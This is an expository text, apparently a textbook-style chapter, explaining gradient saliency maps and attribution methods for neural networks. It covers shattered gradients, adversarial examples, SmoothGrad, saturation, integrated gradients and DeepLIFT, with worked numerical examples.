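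The prediction failed even sooner along the direction in which each encoder was most sensitive. For four of the seven encoders, the median change at which it failed was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest change tested. At a little over one gray level, the features had typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted. Large derivatives can therefore exaggerate the effect of any visible change.

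A rough calculation suggests that the linear prediction still holds across a great many regions. ResNet-50 has several million ReLU units, counting each position of a filter separately. If the 1/N rule applied to it, the nearest edge of a region would be less than a millionth of a unit away, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The network departs from the linear prediction at a median of about 0.15 gray levels, which is a distance of about 0.23 in the same units. This is consistent with Zhang and Wu's finding that neighbouring regions have similar gradients, although the gradients stop being similar well before the change to the image becomes visible.

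The derivatives also changed quickly. In four of the encoders, Szymkowiak and colleagues tracked how fast and in which direction the features moved as the image changed. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the starting direction and 0 means none, agreement fell below 0.5 once the image had changed by about 0.3 to 0.6 gray levels, and below 0.1 after 1.0 to 2.7. These measurements cover whole lists of features, and a single logit could be more stable.

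### Shattered gradients and adversarial examples

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how fast gradients change with the input in ReLU networks with random weights, before any training. Their simplest network had one input, one output and 200 units per layer, and they computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one point gives no information about the value at the next.

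They also proved how fast the correlation between two inputs' gradients falls with depth. Each gradient is a sum over active paths, and with random weights only the paths active for both inputs contribute to the correlation. In their model, each input activates half the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both of two typical inputs. Half the units active for one input are therefore active for the other, so the share of paths in common halves with every layer. Over L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, which for 24 layers is less than one in ten million. In ResNets with batch normalisation it falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√L.

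Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are if anything too linear. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, chosen to make the network misclassify it. In a linear model with weights w_i, changing every feature by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by

ε·(|w_1| + |w_2| + …)

In a linear model with 150,000 pixel values and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by about 6, though the change is invisible. The fast gradient sign method applies the same step to a network, using the signs of its input gradient. An imperceptible step of this kind changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of a method that takes so little computation as evidence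 that networks behave almost linearly over these distances.

That evidence is indirect, because the step succeeds whenever the score moves far enough in the right direction, whether or not it moves as far as predicted. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) tests the linear approximation more directly by comparing the smallest change that fools a network with the size the approximation predicts. The predictions held for small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) follows the linear regions between an image and its adversarial copy. The two images lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account. The result rules out both images sharing one region, but a network can stay nearly linear across many region boundaries if its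 gradient changes little at each.

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested the linear prediction on the steps of two published methods, using four ImageNet classifiers. ODIN, a method for spotting images unlike the training data, takes a step of 0.357 gray levels along the sign of a gradient. Its score moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was 31% to 64% of the prediction. DeepFool, an attack, steps to where the linear approximation places the nearest class boundary. If the approximation were right, the first step would always change the label, but it did so for 8.5% to 39.4% of images. "Almost linear" is therefore too strong a description of these classifiers, although the gradient usually predicts the direction of the change for a very small step.

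Shattered gradients are compatible with this weaker claim. Balduzzi and colleagues compared the gradients of untrained networks at separate inputs, while the adversarial account is about how a network's output changes over one short step from a single input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step also produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, so both effects can occur in the same kind of network.

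The effect of training on shattering is less clear. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce it. In ResNets of 8 to 218 layers, Szymkowiak and colleagues found that the linear prediction held over a shorter distance in deeper networks before training, but that depth made almost no difference after training. In the three larger encoders they tested before and after training, however, training shortened that distance, in one case from 13.2 gray levels to 0.12.

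### Why a map can change when the prediction does not

A network's output can be close to linear while its gradient is very unstable. Consider a function of one input:

f(x) = x + 0.002·sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.002·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.002, so on a graph it would look like a straight line. Its derivative is 1 + 2·cos(1000x), which swings between −1 and 3 as x changes by about 0.003. Two people who computed the gradient at points a tiny distance apart might report opposite effects, one that increasing x strongly increases the output and the other that it decreases the output.

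The cause is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a smooth function of many features and a small change δ, the gradient and the output change by approximately these amounts:

change in the gradient ≈ H·δ

change in the output ≈ ∇f·δ + ½·δ·(H·δ)

If H, the matrix of second derivatives, is large, even a small input change δ can alter the gradient substantially. The output can still change little, because H·δ is multiplied by δ again and because δ can point in a direction where ∇f·δ is close to zero. The predicted class is even more stable, since it changes only if another class gets the highest score.

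Inside a linear region H is zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network changes only at the edges between regions. In the two-unit example, moving from (1.51, 1.49) to (1.49, 1.51) changes the output only from 4.48 to 4.50, but the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2). A map that showed x2 as three times as important as x1 now shows them as equal. When an input crosses many edges in a short distance, these changes in the gradient can add up to a large change in the map.

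In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give an example from a real image classifier. They added slight random noise to a photograph and moved gradually from the original to the noisy copy, which a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The derivatives at each point correctly give the network's sensitivity there, but they can't be the full reason for the decision, because it stayed the same while they changed.

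Lee and colleagues point out that this kind of stability is different from resistance to adversarial examples. A linear model's gradient is the same at every input, but the model is still easy to fool if its weights are large.

### Why saliency maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps usually have bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered that these pixels may really be central to the decision. They also proposed that the derivatives might fluctuate sharply with small changes to the input, which would make the scattered pixels meaningless. Other researchers blamed saturation, where an important feature has a small derivative. Saturation could make an important pixel dark, but it doesn't explain why an unimportant one would be bright.

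Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, objected that nobody had properly tested these hypotheses, and also suggested that networks do not filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. If a background pattern gives a unit a positive z, it passes through the unit's ReLU, and the pattern's pixels get a nonzero derivative even if they hardly affect the decision.

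To test whether saliency maps can highlight useless pixels, Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a patch of random noise. The patch carried no information about the class, and the trained network was about as accurate as before, but its saliency maps were still nonzero on the patch. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps can be "untruthful". The maps did measure sensitivity correctly, because the output changed slightly with the patch, but a pixel can be bright on the map without helping the network classify the image.

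In a second experiment, they blocked internal activations on 100 images. Blocking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the other classes more than blocking activations on the background did. Yet the network seemed to pass object and background activations forward about equally often, as their hypothesis predicts. They judged this by looking at the activations and left a count for later work.

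These explanations can all be partly right. Irrelevant patterns can pass through the network and affect its output slightly, and their effect can vary quickly from one image to the next. How much each explanation matters is still an open question. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) states that it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

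### SmoothGrad

If the noise comes from rapid fluctuations, averaging should remove it. Smilkov and colleagues make n copies of the image, add different random noise to each, compute the gradient for every copy and take the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·Σ ∇S_c(x + noise)

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the SmoothGrad maps to be consistently more coherent than maps from plain gradients or integrated gradients. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

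If the noise on each input of the two-unit network has a standard deviation of 1, the first unit is on for 92% of the noisy copies around (2, 1) and the second for 76%. With many copies, the smoothed gradient there is about (1.08, 2.60) instead of (1, 3). Around (1, 2) it is about (1.60, 2.08) instead of (2, 2). The two smoothed gradients differ by about half as much as the plain ones. They also reflect how often each unit switches nearby, which a plain gradient does not.

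SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average score over noisy copies of the input, rather than the gradient of the network itself. At the recommended noise levels, this average can differ a lot from the network's score on the original input. Those levels are 10% to 20% of the pixel range, or about 25 to 50 gray levels on the 0-to-255 scale. In the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, the linear prediction typically failed before the input had changed by a third of one gray level.

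The evidence that the smoothed maps are better explanations was also weak. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by whether they looked coherent and whether they distinguished two objects in a picture. They acknowledged that the sharper maps may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### The trade-off between smoothness and faithfulness

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat methods like SmoothGrad as explanations of a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the network. They define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the surrogate's gradient, summed over the data. A plain gradient map has no gap because it uses no surrogate.

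They analyse gradient maps by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas and high frequencies for fine grain. Their "expected frequency" averages these frequencies, weighted by how strongly each is present, so a grainy map gets a higher value. They argue mathematically that sharp changes in the network's function make its gradient maps grainier, at least for inputs such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are similar.

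To test the argument, they trained convolutional networks with a smoothed ReLU, which rounds off the kink at zero by an adjustable amount. On all four image sets, the maps became grainier on average as the activation function got closer to a true ReLU.

They then compared explanation methods. Usually nobody can write down the surrogate, so they used the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap:

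| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLUs | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| The same design with smoothed ReLUs | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

All values are multiplied by 10,000. In the ReLU network, SmoothGrad removed much of the graininess in the maps but introduced a large gap. The network with smoothed ReLUs had even smoother maps without a surrogate. SmoothGrad changed little in the vision transformer.

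The stand-in is a weak test of faithfulness because two equally fine-grained maps can highlight different pixels, so a small gap in the table does not show that SmoothGrad's map matches the plain gradient map. The definition of the gap also takes the plain gradient as the standard, which suits users who want the sensitivity at exactly this input. Users interested in contribution, or in sensitivity to visible changes, may have good reason to prefer a map with a gap.

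### Training networks with more stable gradients

Another approach is to train the network so that its gradient changes less. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that pushes each unit's |z| to at least 1 and keeps ‖∇z‖ small at the training images. Both changes increase |z| / ‖∇z‖, so the edges of the regions move away from the data.

On MNIST, this raised the median distance to the edge from 6×10⁻⁴ to 92×10⁻⁴, about 15 times as far, with accuracy still at 98%. When accuracy was allowed to fall to 97%, the median distance rose to 297×10⁻⁴. Even with the 15-fold increase, the 10,000 test images still lay in 9,986 different regions.

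The benefit was much smaller in a realistic network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on photographs of 256 kinds of object, using an approximate version of the penalty. Finding the distance to the edge required too much computation, so they sampled images close to each test image and measured how much the gradient changed. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6%, from 777 to 732, with no loss of accuracy.

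Croce and colleagues use a similar penalty that also pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. They aim to prove that small changes cannot alter a decision, and stable gradients are a by-product. Training on adversarial examples, the usual defence against them, does not seem to stabilise gradients. In the ResNet-50s that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested, this training left the median departure from the linear prediction at 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels.

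Wider regions and smoothed ReLUs help a developer who can still choose the network. They cannot explain the decisions of a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different network, which may use different features to reach the same answers.

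## When an input matters but its gradient is near zero

Training a network to have stable gradients does not guarantee that they show what the output depends on. Where a function has levelled off, its gradient can be stable and still close to zero, even for the feature that raised the output to that level.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found this kind of saturation in several trained networks. In one example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. Painting those areas black raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966. The rest of the picture was therefore enough for the network to give the same label, even though the gradient map highlighted little of the camera.

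Four small functions show how a derivative can vanish where a feature matters:

| Function | Input | Output | Derivative | Fall in output if the feature goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − e^(−5x) | x = 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.993 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| sigmoid(x) | x = 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.49995 |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 for both | 0 for either alone, 1 for both together |

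### A curve that levels off

The function 1 − e^(−5x) has a slope of 5 at x = 0. By x = 1, the output has risen by 0.993 and the slope has fallen to 0.034. Gradient times input therefore assigns x a score of 0.034, about a thirtieth of what x contributed. The slope does predict the effect of tiny changes. Lowering x by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.00035, close to the predicted 0.00034. But halving x lowers the output by 0.075, more than four times the predicted 0.017.

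Sigmoid and tanh units level off in the same way. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of gates in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. A gate is typically a sigmoid unit whose output multiplies a stored value to control how much of it the network keeps. When the gate's output is 0.99, the network keeps nearly all of the value. The input that opened the gate may have been decisive, but the gate's slope at that point is only about 0.01.

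### How ReLU networks go flat

A ReLU network can saturate even though an active ReLU has a slope of 1 however large its input is. The network adds up many ReLUs with positive and negative weights, and the sum can be flat. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the unit switches off when x reaches 1, and further increases in x don't change the output. A sum can also be flat while all its units are on. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), both units are active at x = 2, but their slopes of 1 and −1 cancel. The two formulas compute the same function for inputs of zero or more.

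At x = 2, the full-gradients method of Srinivas and Fleuret attributes the first formula's output to the leading constant. It attributes the second formula's output to the bias of −1 inside the second unit, since the output's derivative with respect to that bias is also −1. The total is right in both cases, but the attribution to a particular bias depends on which formula the network uses, and none of the output is attributed to x.

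A unit that is off passes no gradient back, but the fact that it is off can carry information. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network, and one formula that fits their numbers is

f = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2)

At the reference input (0, 0), the unit outputs 2 and f is 0.5. At (−1, −1), the unit receives −1 and switches off, so f is 0.1 and both of its derivatives are zero. Together, the two input changes turned the unit off, which lowered f by 0.4. Resetting x2 to 0 would raise f to 0.3.

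Saturation can also affect only part of a network, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, point out. In their example, a later step clips a hidden value at 1, so a hidden value of 2 has a derivative of zero although the output depends on it. If other parts of the network are still responding, the saliency map will not be blank. Take

f = min(1, x1) + 0.1·x2

At (2, 1) the output is 1.1, and x1 contributes 1 of that, but the gradient is (0, 0.1). Software usually scales a map so that its largest entry is the brightest, so x2 would appear at full brightness and x1 would be black. Partial saturation like this could produce a map like the one for the camera, with bright pixels in places that contributed little.

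### Confident probabilities

Many classifiers end in a sigmoid or softmax function, which is nearly flat when the model is confident. If p is the probability from a sigmoid, its derivative with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). At a logit of 10, p is 0.99995 and the derivative is about 0.000045. By the chain rule, the derivative of p with respect to each input feature is the logit's derivative with respect to that feature multiplied by this number. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) gives the same expression for a softmax probability and its own logit.

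The size of the effect depends on which output one differentiates. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), on tracing a language model's predictions to its training documents, compares the log-probability, log p, with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, so it also vanishes as the model becomes certain, while the gradient of the log-odds lacks this factor.

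The two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The gradient of p points the same way, since it is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. For a single picture, all three therefore give the same map once the software has scaled it. The shrinking matters when someone adds up or compares gradients from several predictions, because the gradients from confident predictions are tiny relative to the others.

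Sundararajan and colleagues differentiated the probability, and at p = 0.9938 the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.006. This factor dims the whole camera map equally, so it cannot explain why the bright pixels are in the background instead of on the camera.

A common remedy is to differentiate the logit instead of the softmax probability. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying examples that lack some types of input, does this to avoid softmax saturation. Using the logit helps only when the softmax causes the near-zero gradient, because the logit itself can saturate.

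### Redundant evidence

The function min(1, x1 + x2) stops increasing once x1 + x2 reaches 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so both derivatives are zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small ReLU network that computes this function, in effect as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The paper notes that deleting one feature at a time also fails to show that the features matter, because either feature alone keeps the output at 1.

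Redundancy is therefore harder to detect than the saturation in 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where setting x to zero shows that the output depends on it. When two features are redundant, the output falls only if both are removed, just as the $90,000 loan fell through only when both investments were removed. With ten interchangeable features, one would have to remove all ten. The camera experiment has the same weakness, because blacking out the background showed that the network did not need it, but the network may still have used it as additional evidence.

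The final sigmoid can make features redundant for the probability even when they are not redundant for the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper gives the example of sigmoid(x1 + x2) with both features at 100. Deleting one feature leaves the probability at 1 to more than 40 decimal places, while the logit falls from 200 to 100. The logit is therefore more informative than the probability for deletion tests too.

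A derivative can also be zero at a point even when the function varies around it. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1). Both derivatives are zero because the function is at its minimum there, but setting either feature to zero raises the output from 0 to 1.

### Four activation functions on the same task

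The activation function determines how easily a single unit goes flat. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), is a smooth version of the ReLU.

| Activation function | Slope at z = −5 | at z = −1 | at z = 1 | at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus | 0.007 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Sigmoid | 0.007 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| Tanh | 0.0002 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.0002 |

ReLU and softplus are flat only on the negative side, while sigmoid and tanh are flat on both. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so a path through five sigmoid layers shrinks the gradient by a factor of at least 1,000 unless large weights compensate. Smooth functions avoid a slope of exactly zero, but this helps little in practice. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that softplus and GELU, which is a smooth relative of ReLU and common in transformers, have tiny gradients when z is strongly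 negative.

Ancona and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with each of the four functions. They compared five methods, including gradient times input but not the plain gradient. For each picture, they set random groups of pixels to zero and checked how well the pixels' attributions predicted the change in output.

In a fully connected tanh network, gradient times input came closer than the other gradient-based methods to the results of deleting single pixels, although the slopes in the table suggest it should do badly with tanh. Ancona and colleagues take this as a sign that the slope at the picture was close to the average slope between the picture and the same picture with a pixel deleted. Apparently few of the units that mattered were in their flat range. Whether a unit saturates depends on its values of z in the trained network as well as on the shape of its activation function.

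An experiment on a convolutional network with sigmoids found what looks like redundancy between pixels. For a handwritten zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but scoring each pixel by the effect of deleting it alone gave that space low scores. When the researchers removed pixels in order of score, the single-deletion ranking had the larger effect at first, but the integrated gradients ranking overtook it after about 20 pixels. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the centre matters much, because the others still show that it is empty.

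The activation function made a clearer difference to layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that replaces each unit's slope with its output divided by its input. With ReLUs, the method gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. With sigmoid or softplus it failed, and Ancona and colleagues suspect this is because the ratio becomes extremely large when a unit's input is near zero.

### How flat trained networks are

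To test whether large networks saturate, Sundararajan and colleagues gradually brightened 30 ImageNet photographs from black to normal. GoogLeNet's probability for the top class levelled off in every case, and for most photographs this happened when the pixels were at only a fifth of their normal values. It also happened when the final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations in the middle layers levelled off too, so the softmax was not the only cause.

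Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the logit directly. They moved in a straight line from a plain grey image to a photograph of a harvester and recorded the "harvester" logit of Inception-v3, a successor of GoogLeNet. The logit did most of its rising in the first third of the path and then stayed nearly constant. They repeated the measurement for 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The table gives the average fraction of the path at which the logit first passed 90%, 95% and 99% of its total rise:

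| Share of the total rise | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.280 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| 95% | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.602 |
| 99% | 0.493 | 0.606 | 0.759 |

Later work found similar curves. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the logit rose from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports an average curve over 100 ImageNet photographs that starts flat, rises rapidly and then plateaus. Cai and colleagues suspect a long plateau in a Swin transformer, where integrated gradients picked out pixels hardly better than chance, but they did not measure it.

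Saturation also occurs outside image models. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a language model built from LSTM units, which are gated recurrent units, and gradually scaled up the input word vectors. In 19 of 20 passages, the probability of the next word started near zero and was flat by the time the vectors reached full size. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, smaller in magnitude than the 0.0054 for "claimed", whereas integrated gradients gave "more" 0.66. A network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a protein saturated much less, with a flat stretch only in the last tenth of the path. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a claim that the softmax inside transformer attention layers may saturate easily too.

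Sundararajan and colleagues were surprised to find saturation in accurate networks, because saturated units are known to hinder training. They hypothesised that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only once the network has learned those features well. They did not test this by following a network through training.

### What a plateau means for the gradient

The slope of the logit along the path is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times its difference from the baseline. Miglani and colleagues' baseline is a grey image whose pixels are zero after rescaling for the network, so at the photograph this sum equals the total of gradient times input. If the logit is flat there, the total is close to zero. In a ReLU network, the logit equals W(x)·x + b(x), and W(x)·x is this total, so nearly all of the logit comes from b(x), the constant term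 that a saliency map leaves out.

A function can stay constant along a path even when its partial derivatives are nonzero, because their effects can cancel. For example, x1 − x2 stays at 0 along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but its derivatives are 1 and −1 throughout. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient's magnitude in Inception-v3 was largest where the logit rose but remained well above zero on the plateau. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows a similar case, where the slope along the path was close to zero for the last 70% of the path while the gradient stayed large. According to *IG2* (2024), the gradient in such areas points away from the path.

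The four small functions, where the gradient vanishes, are only a partial model of a large network. In an image classifier, the derivatives that built up the score may have shrunk while others remain, as x2's derivative does in min(1, x1) + 0.1·x2. Miglani and colleagues compared gradient-based scores from before and after the logit completed 90% of its rise. In Inception-v3, the agreement between them was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

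Part of the plateau may also reflect the network's tolerance of changes in brightness, which would be less troubling. A dim photograph of a harvester still shows a harvester, and Sundararajan and colleagues remark that one would expect a network to tolerate such changes. Moving along the path changes the contrast of the whole picture at once, so it does not show how the network responds when a single object disappears.

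### Is a zero gradient an error?

Zero is the correct derivative of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, because the output stays at 1 if x rises by any amount or falls by up to 1. Someone who uses the derivative to check whether adjusting x slightly would improve the result will correctly conclude that it would not.

Critics of the gradient want it to measure something other than local sensitivity. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) see a limitation in the fact that gradients describe the output's behaviour only at one input and not over a range. Sarpong and Commey note that saliency maps fail an axiom called sensitivity, under which any feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the axiom concerns contribution, while the gradient is an exact measure of sensitivity in the ordinary sense. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly write that criticising gradients for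 saturation means judging a local method by a standard close to global attribution.

Even the claim that x matters at x = 2 depends on which other value of x we compare it with. Compared with x = 0, x accounts for the whole output of 1, but compared with x = 1.5 it accounts for none of it, because the output is also 1 there.

This defence holds as long as people read the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the model relies on. Suppose x1 in min(1, x1) + 0.1·x2 is the strength of the watermark in the cat pictures, and compare this model with 1 + 0.1·x2, which ignores the watermark. At (2, 1), both models output 1.1 and have the gradient (0, 0.1). Without the watermark, the first model's output would fall to 0.1, while the second's would not change. The two models are identical wherever x1 is above 1, so a developer can tell them apart only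 by testing them on inputs where x1 is below 1.

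## Explaining the change from a reference input with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can distinguish these two models because they measure how much a model's output changes from a baseline input to the actual input and divide that change among the features. With (0, 0) as the baseline, both methods assign x1 an attribution of 1 in the model that uses the watermark and 0 in the model that ignores it.

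### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and average the gradient over the points on it. A feature's attribution is its average derivative times the amount by which the feature changed:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

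For the clipped function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average derivative is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. For the redundant pair, min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), both derivatives are 1 until the features reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each feature gets 0.5.

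In practice, a sum replaces the integral:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. Create m inputs, evenly spaced on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient at each of them and take the mean.
4. Multiply the mean, entry by entry, by x − x′.

On the clipped function, five steps give 0.8 instead of 1, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two outputs, and to add steps if the two don't match.

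The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* illustrates integrated gradients with a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over the pixels, came to only 0.000046 and highlighted pixels below a bridge. As the image was darkened towards black, the probability stayed flat until the brightness fell to about a fifth of normal. Below that level, the gradients were much larger and highlighted the boat and its spout of water.

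### Why the attributions add up

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). To see why, follow the output along the path as a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(x′ + α·(x − x′))

By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of each feature's derivative times the rate at which that feature moves:

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 
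turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the attributions. The result still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, as long as the function is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere.

The same proof works for a curved or bent path, so completeness alone does not determine how to divide the credit. For the redundant pair, a path that raises x1 from 0 to 1 before changing x2 would give x1 a credit of 1 and x2 a credit of 0.

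### The case for the straight line

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with axioms, properties that they think any attribution method should have. Besides completeness, they use these:

- If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. This is the sensitivity axiom that the plain gradient fails, and it follows from completeness.
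- A feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however they compute it. This is implementation invariance.
- If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Two features that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values at the input and at the baseline, get equal scores.

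Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economic research on how to divide the cost of a joint project among its users. The theorem implies that only methods that integrate gradients along paths satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and the properties about irrelevant features and weighted sums. They then prove that, among single paths, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally.

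The restriction to a single path matters because averaging over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the credit each feature receives. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit because x1 is the smaller value along the whole path. Shapley–Shubik gives each feature 0.5 because the output rises only when the last feature is switched, and each feature is last in one of the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective", and they favour their own method partly because it needs far fewer runs of the network.

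*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey think that such results strengthen the case for it, but they point out that each result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore give good reasons to choose integrated gradients over the most similar methods, but they do not show that a particular user can answer their question with its scores.

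### DeepLIFT's finite slopes

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs no path. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline and records the value of every unit both times. It then works backwards like backpropagation, but at each activation function it replaces the slope with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input:

multiplier = Δy / Δz = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

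Here z and z′ are the values the unit receives for the input and the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues call this formula the rescale rule, and when Δz is close to zero they use the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by a tiny number. DeepLIFT multiplies by the weights on connections, as usual. A feature's attribution is its total multiplier times its own change, x_i − x′_i.

In the clipped function, the ReLU's input is 1 at the baseline and −1 at x = 2, so its output falls from 1 to 0. Its multiplier is −1/−2 = 0.5, although the slope at x = 2 is zero. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so the multiplier for the whole function is also 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives x an attribution of 1 again.

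Biases get no credit, because they are the same in both runs and cancel in the differences. This also removes a jump that affects gradient times input. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input credits x with 0 just below x = 10. At x = 10.1, where the output is 0.1, it credits x with 10.1 and the bias with −10. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both credit x with 0.1 there.

The rescale rule can still assign zero attribution to a feature that affects the output. A small network can compute the smaller of two values as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's output equals its input, so x1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU. The rule therefore attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, even though setting x1 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

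Shrikumar and colleagues therefore offer another rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately. It measures each part's effect on the unit's output with and without the other part, then averages the two results. In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. The positive part raises the output by 3 on its own and by 2 when the negative part is present, or 2.5 on average. The negative part lowers the output by 0 on its own and by 1 when the positive part is present, or 0.5 on average. The two features then receive 0.5 each.

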